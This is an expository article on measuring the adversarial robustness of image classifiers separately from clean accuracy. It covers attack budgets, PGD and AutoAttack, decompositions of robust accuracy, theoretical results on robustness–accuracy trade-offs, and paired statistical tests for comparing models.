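# Measuring adversarial robustness separately from test accuracy

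## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and degree of fit

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, then score it on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly. Adversarial robustness, a separate property, is how well the classifier performs when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail.

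A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one published defence that had 93.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack. Some training methods produce models that are far more accurate under attack, but usually less accurate on clean data. It is harder to tell whether the two properties change independently. A new model may be harder to fool than an old one because it is better at the ordinary task, or because of a change that its test accuracy does not reflect. Researchers have studied this question through theory, surveys of many models and controlled experiments. All of that work depends on the choice of measure, and several of the possible measures have confusingly similar names.

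### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, without changing its true label. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value; under ℓ2, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, fixes ε at 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attack raise or lower each value by up to 8. The budget is kept small so that a picture of a frog is still a picture of a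 frog after the change.

The usual way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It relies on the loss L, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. From the original image, or a random point near it, the attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

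x(next) = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π projects the perturbed image back into the allowed set. The attack repeats this step tens of times, often from several starting points.

An adversarial example may exist even if PGD doesn't find one. Computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues note, so accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on it. Researchers therefore commonly run several different kinds of attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines four. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and an input counts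 as robust only if all four fail.

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and fits the model to them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced 16 of every 32 ImageNet training images with adversarial versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general form as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the model parameters that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. Adversarial training remains a leading defence a decade later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On average, their clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of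 the same or a similar design.

### Five measurements

The table lists five quantities and their values for a classifier that labels every picture "frog", on a test set with ten equally common classes.

| Measurement | What it counts | The "frog" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, A | Share of all test inputs that the model gets right when unmodified | 10% |
| Robust accuracy, R | Share of all test inputs that it gets right both before and after the attack | 10% |
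| Conditional robustness, C | Of the inputs it gets right when unmodified, the share it still gets right under attack | 100% |
| Perturbation stability, S | Share of all inputs whose prediction, right or wrong, does not change within the budget | 100% |
| Minimum distortion | Size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a given input | Zero for the nine wrong classes; no such change exists for frogs |

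Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, introduced perturbation stability as a metric and showed that a model is robust on an input exactly when it is both correct and stable on it. If the model is robust, it predicts the true label y at every point within the perturbation budget. The original input is one of those points, so the model is correct on it, and the prediction is y throughout, so the model is also stable. Conversely, if the model predicts y on the original input and no perturbation within the budget changes that prediction, it predicts y at every point within the budget and is therefore robust.

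The frog classifier shows why both halves are necessary. Its stability is perfect because no perturbation can change its answer, yet it is wrong nine times in ten. Wu and colleagues make the same point about an untrained network that always outputs one label. The frog classifier's conditional robustness is also perfect, since the few pictures it gets right stay right under any perturbation. Neither C nor S is very informative without clean accuracy.

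*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that when accuracy is below one half, raising robustness lowers accuracy on perturbed inputs. With two classes, this happens because a perturbation that flips a wrong answer makes it right, and a more stable model has fewer of these flips. Robust accuracy, as defined in the table, doesn't count these corrections because it requires the model to be right both before and after the attack.

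Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the difference between stability and robust accuracy to different definitions of a successful attack. Under one definition, an attack succeeds if the prediction changes, which matches stability. Under another, it succeeds if the new prediction differs from the original input's true label, which matches robust accuracy. A third compares the new prediction with the true label of the altered input. All three agree if the model classifies every original input correctly and small changes never alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, add that the definitions nearly agree in practice for accurate classifiers. That is fair for a single good model, but it helps little when comparing models whose accuracy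 differs. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy can have a stability anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the inputs it originally misclassified keep the same prediction under attack.

The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous in the same way. It often means one minus conditional robustness (C), which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) prefer a success rate to robust accuracy because robust accuracy reflects a model's clean performance as much as its intrinsic robustness. But their formula counts changed predictions over all inputs, including those the model already misclassified, so it equals one minus stability. A reader who mistakes it for one minus C will misjudge any model with appreciable clean error.

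Minimum distortion also has two versions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the smallest change that flips the predicted label. This version ignores true labels, so its average measures something like stability. The version in the table uses the smallest change that results in a misclassification, so an input that the model already gets wrong scores zero. Clean and robust accuracy can both be computed from this second version. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distortion exceeds ε, and clean accuracy is that share when ε is zero.

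McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, call the plot of robust accuracy against ε the accuracy-perturbation curve. The curve shows differences that a single ε can miss, since two models can tie at 8/255 and differ widely at 4/255. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but that number still depends on clean accuracy. Over a large enough range of ε, the area equals the average minimum distortion over all inputs, which is clean accuracy A multiplied by the average over the inputs the model gets right. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore warns against using the area to compare models with different clean accuracies.

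### Splitting a change in robust accuracy

Since robust inputs are those that are correct and stable, their share is the share of correct inputs times the share of those that are also stable:

R = A × C

This is exact because it follows from counting. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which studies a type of neural classifier from the early 1990s, reports its main results as C and uses the formula to convert them to R, to check that its rankings don't depend on which measure is used. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had gone the other way, dividing accuracy on adversarial images by accuracy on clean ones to measure robustness, because clean accuracy kept rising as they enlarged their networks. They also observed that a ratio above one suggests a defective attack, since a working attack should never make the model more accurate.

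In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, model A classifies 800 correctly, and 400 of those stay correct under attack. Model B classifies 900 correctly, and 450 of those stay correct. Researchers could truthfully report that robust accuracy rose from 40% to 45%. But conditional robustness, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, is 50% for both models. The gain comes entirely from model B's higher clean accuracy.

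For any two models the change in R divides into an accuracy part and a robustness part. With 1 for the old model and 2 for the new,

R₂ − R₁ = (A₂ − A₁) × (C₁ + C₂)/2 + (C₂ − C₁) × (A₁ + A₂)/2

For models A and B, the accuracy part is 10 points × 0.5, which is the full five points, and the robustness part is zero. Averaging the old and new values is a convention. Holding C at its old value instead would shift the shares a little. Taking logarithms avoids the choice, because log R = log A + log C.

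The figures in Croce and Hein illustrate the split. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra data, has 89.69% and 59.53%. Of the 15.5-point gain in robust accuracy, about 1.5 points come from higher clean accuracy and 14 from higher conditional robustness. Clean accuracy's share is also about a tenth in the logarithmic version. A 2019 network by Wang and Zhang has higher clean accuracy than the Mądry network, at 92.80%, but its robust accuracy is only 29.35%. Its higher clean accuracy adds about 2.3 points of robust accuracy, while its lower conditional robustness subtracts about 17.

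C is calculated over 800 images for model A and 900 for model B. The images that only model B classifies correctly may be harder or easier to protect than the rest, so the models need paired comparisons.

A related split uses a sum instead of a product. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019), which introduced the training method TRADES, divides robust error, 1 − R, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is 1 − A. Boundary error is the share of all inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. In the notation above, boundary error is A − R. Model A has 20% natural error and 40% boundary error, while model B has 10% and 45%. Model B has the higher boundary error even though a correctly classified image is equally likely to survive in both models. Model B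 therefore looks more fragile when judged by the gap between clean and robust accuracy, and more robust when judged by R alone, but both differences come from its higher clean accuracy.

### Three meanings of "independently"

People who report that robustness moves independently of accuracy may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The simplest case is when robustness rises while clean accuracy stays level. Checking for it requires A and R for both models, measured on the same test set under the same attack and budget, with enough images to distinguish no change in A from a slight rise. If A is unchanged, any change in R is a change in C, and no further adjustment is needed. The same test works when robustness falls. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a breakdown in adversarial training with a single-step attack, which takes little compute.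 Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), but clean accuracy does not fall, so the breakdown doesn't show up in the ordinary test score.

Clean and robust accuracy often both change, and a claim of greater robustness then has to be that robust accuracy rose by more than the change in clean accuracy explains. This requires a baseline that predicts robust accuracy from clean accuracy. One baseline holds C constant, which predicts 45% for model B, the same as its actual robust accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) provides another, developed for test photographs that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, without an attacker. It fits a trend across many standard models that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the original one. A model's "effective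 robustness" is how far its accuracy on the shifted set is above that trend.

The same idea applies to attacks, but it needs a different baseline. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that ℓ∞ robustness does not follow a linear trend, because ordinarily trained models have little or none of it while several defences provide a good deal. A baseline drawn from ordinary models would lie close to zero, and almost any adversarially trained model would exceed it, so a useful baseline has to come from models with comparable training. Plotting C against A is also more informative than correlating A with R across models, because A is a factor of R and some correlation is there by construction.

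The remaining claim, that some intervention can change one property without changing the other, is causal. Even a large collection of finished models is weak evidence for it, because the models differ in architecture, data and training recipe at once. Testing it requires an experiment that changes one thing, repeats the training from several random starting points, and each time records A, C and how closely the model fits its training data. Kurakin and colleagues give a small example. When they switched off label smoothing or dropout, which both restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points and accuracy on adversarial examples rose by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay, another form of regularisation, lowered both. These effects are slight, and the networks resisted only weak, single-step attacks, so they are weak evidence. Still,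 they illustrate the kind of evidence needed and show that the effect of reducing regularisation depends on which form is reduced.

### Varying the degree of fit

Many of these experiments change the degree of fit, meaning how closely a model matches its training data. Researchers usually measure it by accuracy or loss on the training set, often alongside the gap between training and test accuracy. They have five main ways to vary it.

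Training time takes the least compute to vary, since saving copies of a model as it trains yields a series from one run. Changing the amount of training data changes the degree of fit because a network of a given size can fit a small training set more closely than a large one. Experimenters add label noise by replacing a chosen share of the training labels with wrong ones, which a big enough network will eventually reproduce along with the right ones. Regularisation includes dropout, weight decay and similar methods, and in adversarial training also the weight that the loss gives to stable predictions. Model size usually means width or depth. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in each layer by factors from 0.5 to 2, and Wu and colleagues compared networks of several widths.

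Changing the amount of training data or label noise can affect clean test accuracy as well as fit. More data tends to raise test accuracy while making the training set harder to fit, whereas label noise can lower test accuracy even when the network fits the training set perfectly. Two models with the same degree of fit can therefore have quite different clean accuracies, so an experimenter who varies fit has to record accuracy separately.

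In adversarial training, fit has to be tracked separately for the clean training images and their adversarial versions, because the two can differ. In the breakdown that Teymourian and colleagues describe, accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rises, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy against PGD collapses. The network has fitted the particular perturbations it trained on but remains vulnerable to nearly all others within the same budget.

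## What theory says about robustness and accuracy moving separately

A linear classifier with two inputs can lose most of its robustness while its clean accuracy barely changes. Suppose two classes centre on +1 and −1 along x₁, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Along x₂ both centre on zero with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the data form two long, thin clouds lying end to end. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x₁ + t·x₂, where t is the weight on x₂. At t = 0 the boundary passes through the gap between the clouds, perpendicular to their length. As t increases, the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to them.

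| t | Clean accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary | Robust accuracy (ℓ2, ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.96% | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 0.32 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 99.92% | 0.10 | 49.4% |
| 30 | 99.08% | 0.03 | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 0.01 | under 0.01% |

Clean accuracy depends on how often natural variation in the data pushes a score across zero. The variance of the score is 0.3² + t² × 0.01², which rises only from 0.09 at t = 0 to 0.10 at t = 10. A test set of 10,000 inputs would contain about four errors at t = 0 and eight at t = 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. But an attacker can make changes that almost never occur in the data. At t = 10, moving x₂ by 0.1, or ten standard deviations, changes the score by 1, which is enough to move a class mean to the boundary. Increasing the tilt eventually lowers clean accuracy too, but only at values of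 t far above those that eliminate robust accuracy.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, analyze this mechanism for linear classifiers in general. For two normally distributed coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.000001, they calculate that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of predictions. If the second coordinate does not vary at all, no predictions change.

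They also looked for tilting in practice, using linear support vector machines (classifiers that seek the widest gap between two classes) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. As they weakened the regularisation over seven settings, the angle between the machine's boundary and that of the simplest classifier, which picks the class with the nearer mean, grew steadily from 5% to 92% of a right angle. The classifier became steadily more fragile, with adversarial examples moving closer to the original images, while its test error fell at first and then rose as training error approached zero.

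Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction, a routine preprocessing step, produced an extreme case. It slightly lowered test error, to 1.5%, but put huge weights on directions that held little more than rounding error. Adversarial examples then lay about 10⁻¹⁸ from the originals.

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that something similar happens in deep networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) supports this conjecture for small networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Gradient updates to the first layer are combinations of training inputs, so they don't change its random initial weights in directions outside the subspace. The output therefore stays sensitive to input changes in those directions, although ordinary test data never vary in them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and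 Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### When accuracy needs fragile features

In the tilted example, t = 0 is best for both accuracy and robustness, so there is no trade-off. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem where the trade-off is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The input also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

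Each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d of them gives over 99% clean accuracy once η is at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class.

The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p at 95%, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The reasoning takes only a few steps. In 5% of clean inputs the strong feature points to the wrong class. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can get at most a fifth of those wrong, so in at least four fifths of them it must follow the weak features and ignore the strong one. An attacker can take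 an input whose strong feature is correct, reverse its weak features, and produce something indistinguishable from one of those cases. The classifier will then follow the weak features to the wrong answer at least four times in five. It survives on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. (The remaining 5% cannot raise this limit.)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so giving up a few points of clean accuracy can greatly increase robustness. But even in this model, clean accuracy does not determine robustness. When η = 3/√d, averaging 30% of the weak features also gives 95% clean accuracy, but only 5% robust accuracy. The model forces a trade-off only above 95% clean accuracy. Below that, the training objective determines which classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising a standard loss over linear classifiers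 yields more than 99% clean and less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas minimising the adversarial version yields the classifier with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

The theorem holds for every classifier, however complex, even with unlimited training data, but it relies on restrictive assumptions about the data. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, and when it is, the input must contain no other evidence that survives the attack. The attack budget must also be at least 2η, which is large enough to reverse the weak features completely. The theorem does not establish whether photographs fit the assumptions about the data, which is an empirical question.

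### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so perturbing two images of different classes towards each other would close only 0.062 of the gap. Three other datasets, including MNIST, also had gaps wider than twice the usual budget after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

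They then proved that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for budgets up to r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest point each class could contain, and picks the closest class. An unperturbed input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the prediction stays the same.

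This shows that robustness does not always have to reduce accuracy, but it is much less useful for working out how to achieve both. The classifier in the proof depends on every image that each class could contain, which no finite training set provides. Replacing the full classes with the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not guaranteed to be both accurate and robust, because a test image can be 0.22 away from the nearest training image of the wrong class and still farther from every training image of its own class.

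The measured gap is also weaker evidence about the classes than it first appears. If someone shuffled all the labels in a dataset, images with different labels would still be some distance apart, as long as no two images were nearly identical, and the theorem would still imply that a robust classifier exists for the meaningless labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured images, while their theorem concerns whole distributions. They argue that any close pairs from different classes are too rare to turn up in the test sets. That is reasonable for benchmark accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a training method could find the classifier they describe with a feasible amount of data.

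The networks that Yang and colleagues trained fell far short of combining high accuracy with robustness. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Their most robust network without dropout, trained with TRADES, had 84.46% and 48.58%. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to current training methods. Bunzel finds that the newest robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary ones, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

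Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring a gap between the classes. They compare the decision boundaries of the most accurate possible classifier and the classifier that does best under attack, with no restriction on the shape of either boundary. For a small attack budget ε, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth enough. They assume that the two classes have continuous densities and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other away from the boundary. Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature takes only two values, so it does not fit these assumptions.

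Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to earlier trade-offs "over low-complexity hypothesis classes", and describe the Tsipras theorem as one about linear classifiers. The theorem applies more broadly, because in its model the attacked inputs are indistinguishable from clean inputs of the other class, so a more flexible classifier would not remove the trade-off. When Morris and colleagues extend their own result to finite training sets, the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for images their result, too, is only about which classifiers exist.

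### When accuracy limits robustness

All of this leaves room for robustness to improve at a fixed clean accuracy. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, describe a problem where that room almost disappears. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. For any classifier at all, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most about

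Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The bound comes from the geometry of spheres. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest on average from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, wherever the pole is, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the formula bounds the average distance to the nearest error at 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the distance.

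Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on up to five amounts of data and measured each at several points in training. The average distance to the nearest error was always close to the maximum possible for the network's error rate. On this problem, robustness and accuracy therefore moved together, and a network could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

This connection may still not show up on a test set. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack that searched only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. In another experiment, the researchers started a simpler network at a solution with no errors and continued training it. Its average loss on random test points kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples, so the true error rate had risen above zero. The theorem relates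 robustness to this true error rate, which may be far too small to measure.

The bound also assumes that the data varies equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues point out that images of digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others. To test the effect, they chose flat boundaries in the space of MNIST images and treated everything beyond each one as an error. A boundary across the direction of greatest variation put 1% of images in error, at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a typical image. A boundary across a direction with little variation put only 0.01% in error, but at an average distance of 0.084. The errors are nearly eighty times closer in the second case even though the error rate is a hundred times lower, which is another example of boundary tilting.

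An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. No bound based on the error rate alone could therefore explain its fragility, and networks on MNIST could become much more robust without making fewer errors. The spheres show that fragility need not come from a flaw in the network, but they are a poor guide to how closely robustness and accuracy are linked in images.

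### Fitting noisy labels

A network can fit wrong labels in its training set perfectly and still do well on clean test data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, show how such a network can be highly vulnerable to attack. Suppose that each training label is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and that a classifier reproduces every label. The classifier then gives a wrong answer at each mislabelled training point. These errors may occupy regions so small that a random test input almost never lands in one, but an attacker can move an input there if a mislabelled point lies within the budget.

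The theorem gives a training set size above which robust accuracy is, with high probability, at most 75%. If covering the region that contains the data takes N balls with a radius of half the perturbation budget, that size is about 8N divided by the label noise rate, times a logarithmic factor. This holds for any distribution within a bounded region and any classifier that fits all the training labels, because almost all well-populated balls will contain a mislabelled point.

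The difficulty is that N can be enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a perturbation budget of 0.2 would require some 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, yet in experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, label noise damaged robustness with only 50,000. A better proof could not close this gap without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal also show that for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples, where d is the number of dimensions, and remains robust on nearly all inputs. The examples are so far apart that a small region of error around each mislabelled one leaves hardly any other inputs vulnerable to attack.

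If label noise makes real networks less robust, the shape of the errors they learn must be part of the reason. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with two classifiers that fit the same labels, using data on a line in a plane. The first confines each error to a tiny interval on the line and stays robust. The second makes T-shaped errors, narrow where they touch the line and wide just above it, so a slight upward push moves many correctly classified inputs into the wrong region. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that neural networks resemble the second classifier.

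The kind of label noise also matters. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, the networks were almost as robust as ones trained on correct labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, find a starker split between accuracy and robustness in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. They study a model that has more parameters than training examples and uses the smallest weights that fit the noisy data exactly. Under conditions that make overfitting benign, the model's ordinary squared error (measured against the true function) approaches zero as the training set grows, but its squared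 error under an ℓ2 attack with any fixed budget grows without limit.

The mechanism is the same as for the tilted boundary, but in many dimensions. An attacker with budget α can change a linear prediction by α times the length of the weight vector, so the error under attack is at least α² times the squared length. Ordinary error multiplies each squared mistake in the weights by the variance of the data in that direction. In the two-coordinate example, t = 10 adds only 0.01 to the variance of the score but adds 100 to the squared length of the weight vector. The regression model has the same problem because it puts weight on many directions in which the data vary little in order to reproduce noise exactly. Hao and Zhang find that an exact fit does not cause this harm when the labels contain no noise.

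They also show that penalizing large weights may not help. If the variances and the true weights both decline slowly enough from one direction to the next, and noise is neither too weak nor too strong, any penalty that keeps the error under attack bounded makes ordinary error shrink at a slower rate. If either declines quickly, a model that keeps only the leading directions can do well on both kinds of error.

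Hao and Zhang extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. The proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples, and *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that nearly all the theory of benign overfitting in neural networks has a similar requirement. MNIST does not meet this requirement, since it has 784 pixels per image and tens of thousands of training images. The result is also about squared error, and a large squared error under attack does not necessarily mean that a large share of labels change.

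Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extend the analysis beyond linear models to every method that fits noisy data exactly, assuming the true function is smooth. Measured by ordinary error, the best of these methods can learn as fast as any method, but under attack they incur an extra error that depends on the largest noise value within the attacker's reach. Fitting the data only to within a tolerance large enough to absorb the noise avoids this extra error. More data can make an exact fit less robust, because more noisy points come within the attacker's reach. This argument has the same limitation as Paleka and Sanyal's in high dimensions, where a small perturbation will rarely reach any training point.

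Fitting noise is not always harmful, either. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on both clean and attacked data. They assume little noise, moderate perturbations, two well-separated clusters of data, and more dimensions than the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images that means billions of dimensions, so their theorem, like Hao and Zhang's, does not describe image classifiers.

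### What theory leaves to measurement

In theory, robustness can change while clean accuracy stays the same, and the two can also rise together or move in opposite directions. Theory also offers different explanations for the same result. Suppose a new training method raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by two points. The network may have stopped using weak but informative features, as in the Tsipras model, in which case some of the loss may be unavoidable. Or it may have removed a needless tilt in its decision boundary and lost the two points because of an unrelated flaw in the method, in which case a better method could recover them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two accuracy figures alone.

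Researchers cannot settle the matter by checking the assumptions either, because nobody knows the distribution of photographs, how far apart its classes are, or how much of a network's accuracy depends on features that an attacker can reverse. They have to rely on controlled experiments on trained networks. The effects may be small, and an ordinary test set may not detect the accompanying change in clean accuracy, as the tilted boundary and the spheres both show.

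## Paired subsets and statistical tests

Two models with the same conditional robustness may not be equally robust on the same images. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, models A and B both have a conditional robustness of 50%. Suppose B correctly classifies the same 800 images as A, plus 100 harder ones. If B stays correct under attack on 440 of the 800 but only 10 of the 100, its robustness on the shared 800 images is 55%, compared with 50% for A.

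| Images | A stays correct under attack | B stays correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 that both models get right when clean | 400 (50%) | 440 (55%) |
| The 100 that only B gets right when clean | none | 10 (10%) |
| All the images each model gets right when clean | 400 of 800 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |

B is five points more robust on the shared images. Its overall figure drops to 50% because its higher clean accuracy adds 100 fragile images to the denominator.

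The formula used earlier to split a change in robust accuracy attributed the whole five-point gain to clean accuracy. It treated the newly correct images as equally easy to protect as the rest, but here they are much harder. Counting image by image gives a different split. Of B's 50 extra robust images, both models classify 40 correctly and only B classifies the other 10 correctly, so four of the five points come from better protection of the same images. Both splits add up to the right total, but the second requires the result for each image, which cannot be recovered from a table of accuracies.

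### The common-correct subset

The shared images in this example form a common-correct subset, which consists of the test inputs that every compared model classifies correctly before any perturbation. Measuring every model on this subset gives them all the same denominator, but it has drawbacks.

The common-correct subset over-represents easy images. An image that several models all get right tends to lie farther from their decision boundaries than one that some of them get wrong, so robustness on the subset usually overstates robustness on the rest. A comparison on the subset also misses changes confined to harder images, so it could miss most of the benefit of a new training method that mainly protected borderline images.

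A paired subset, which contains only the images that every model classifies correctly, shrinks as researchers add models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, drew 1,000 random ImageNet images and found only 327 that all 18 of their models classified correctly. The weakest model has 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so it alone would remove nearly 600 images from a typical sample of that size. Adding or dropping one weak model can therefore change the measured robustness of all the others. For the same reason, robustness figures from different studies' subsets are not comparable.

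In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) chose images until the subset reached a fixed size of ten training images per class. This prevents the subset from shrinking, but it still favors easy images. Giving each pair of models its own subset keeps more images, but different pairs are then compared on different images, so B can beat A, C can beat B and A can beat C. Reporting robust accuracy on the whole test set alongside the subset result and the subset's size shows how much the selection matters.

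### McNemar's test and the paired interval

Testing two models, A and B, on the same images also makes chance differences smaller. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total number of images. B's accuracy minus A's is then (c − b)/n.

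McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between b and c. If the models are equally accurate on the kind of images the test set represents, an image on which they disagree is as likely to favour A as B. The number favouring B then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The difference c − b has twice that standard deviation, so the test statistic is

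z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

An interval shows how large the difference might be. Score each image +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy, d = (c − b)/n. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − d². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

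SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

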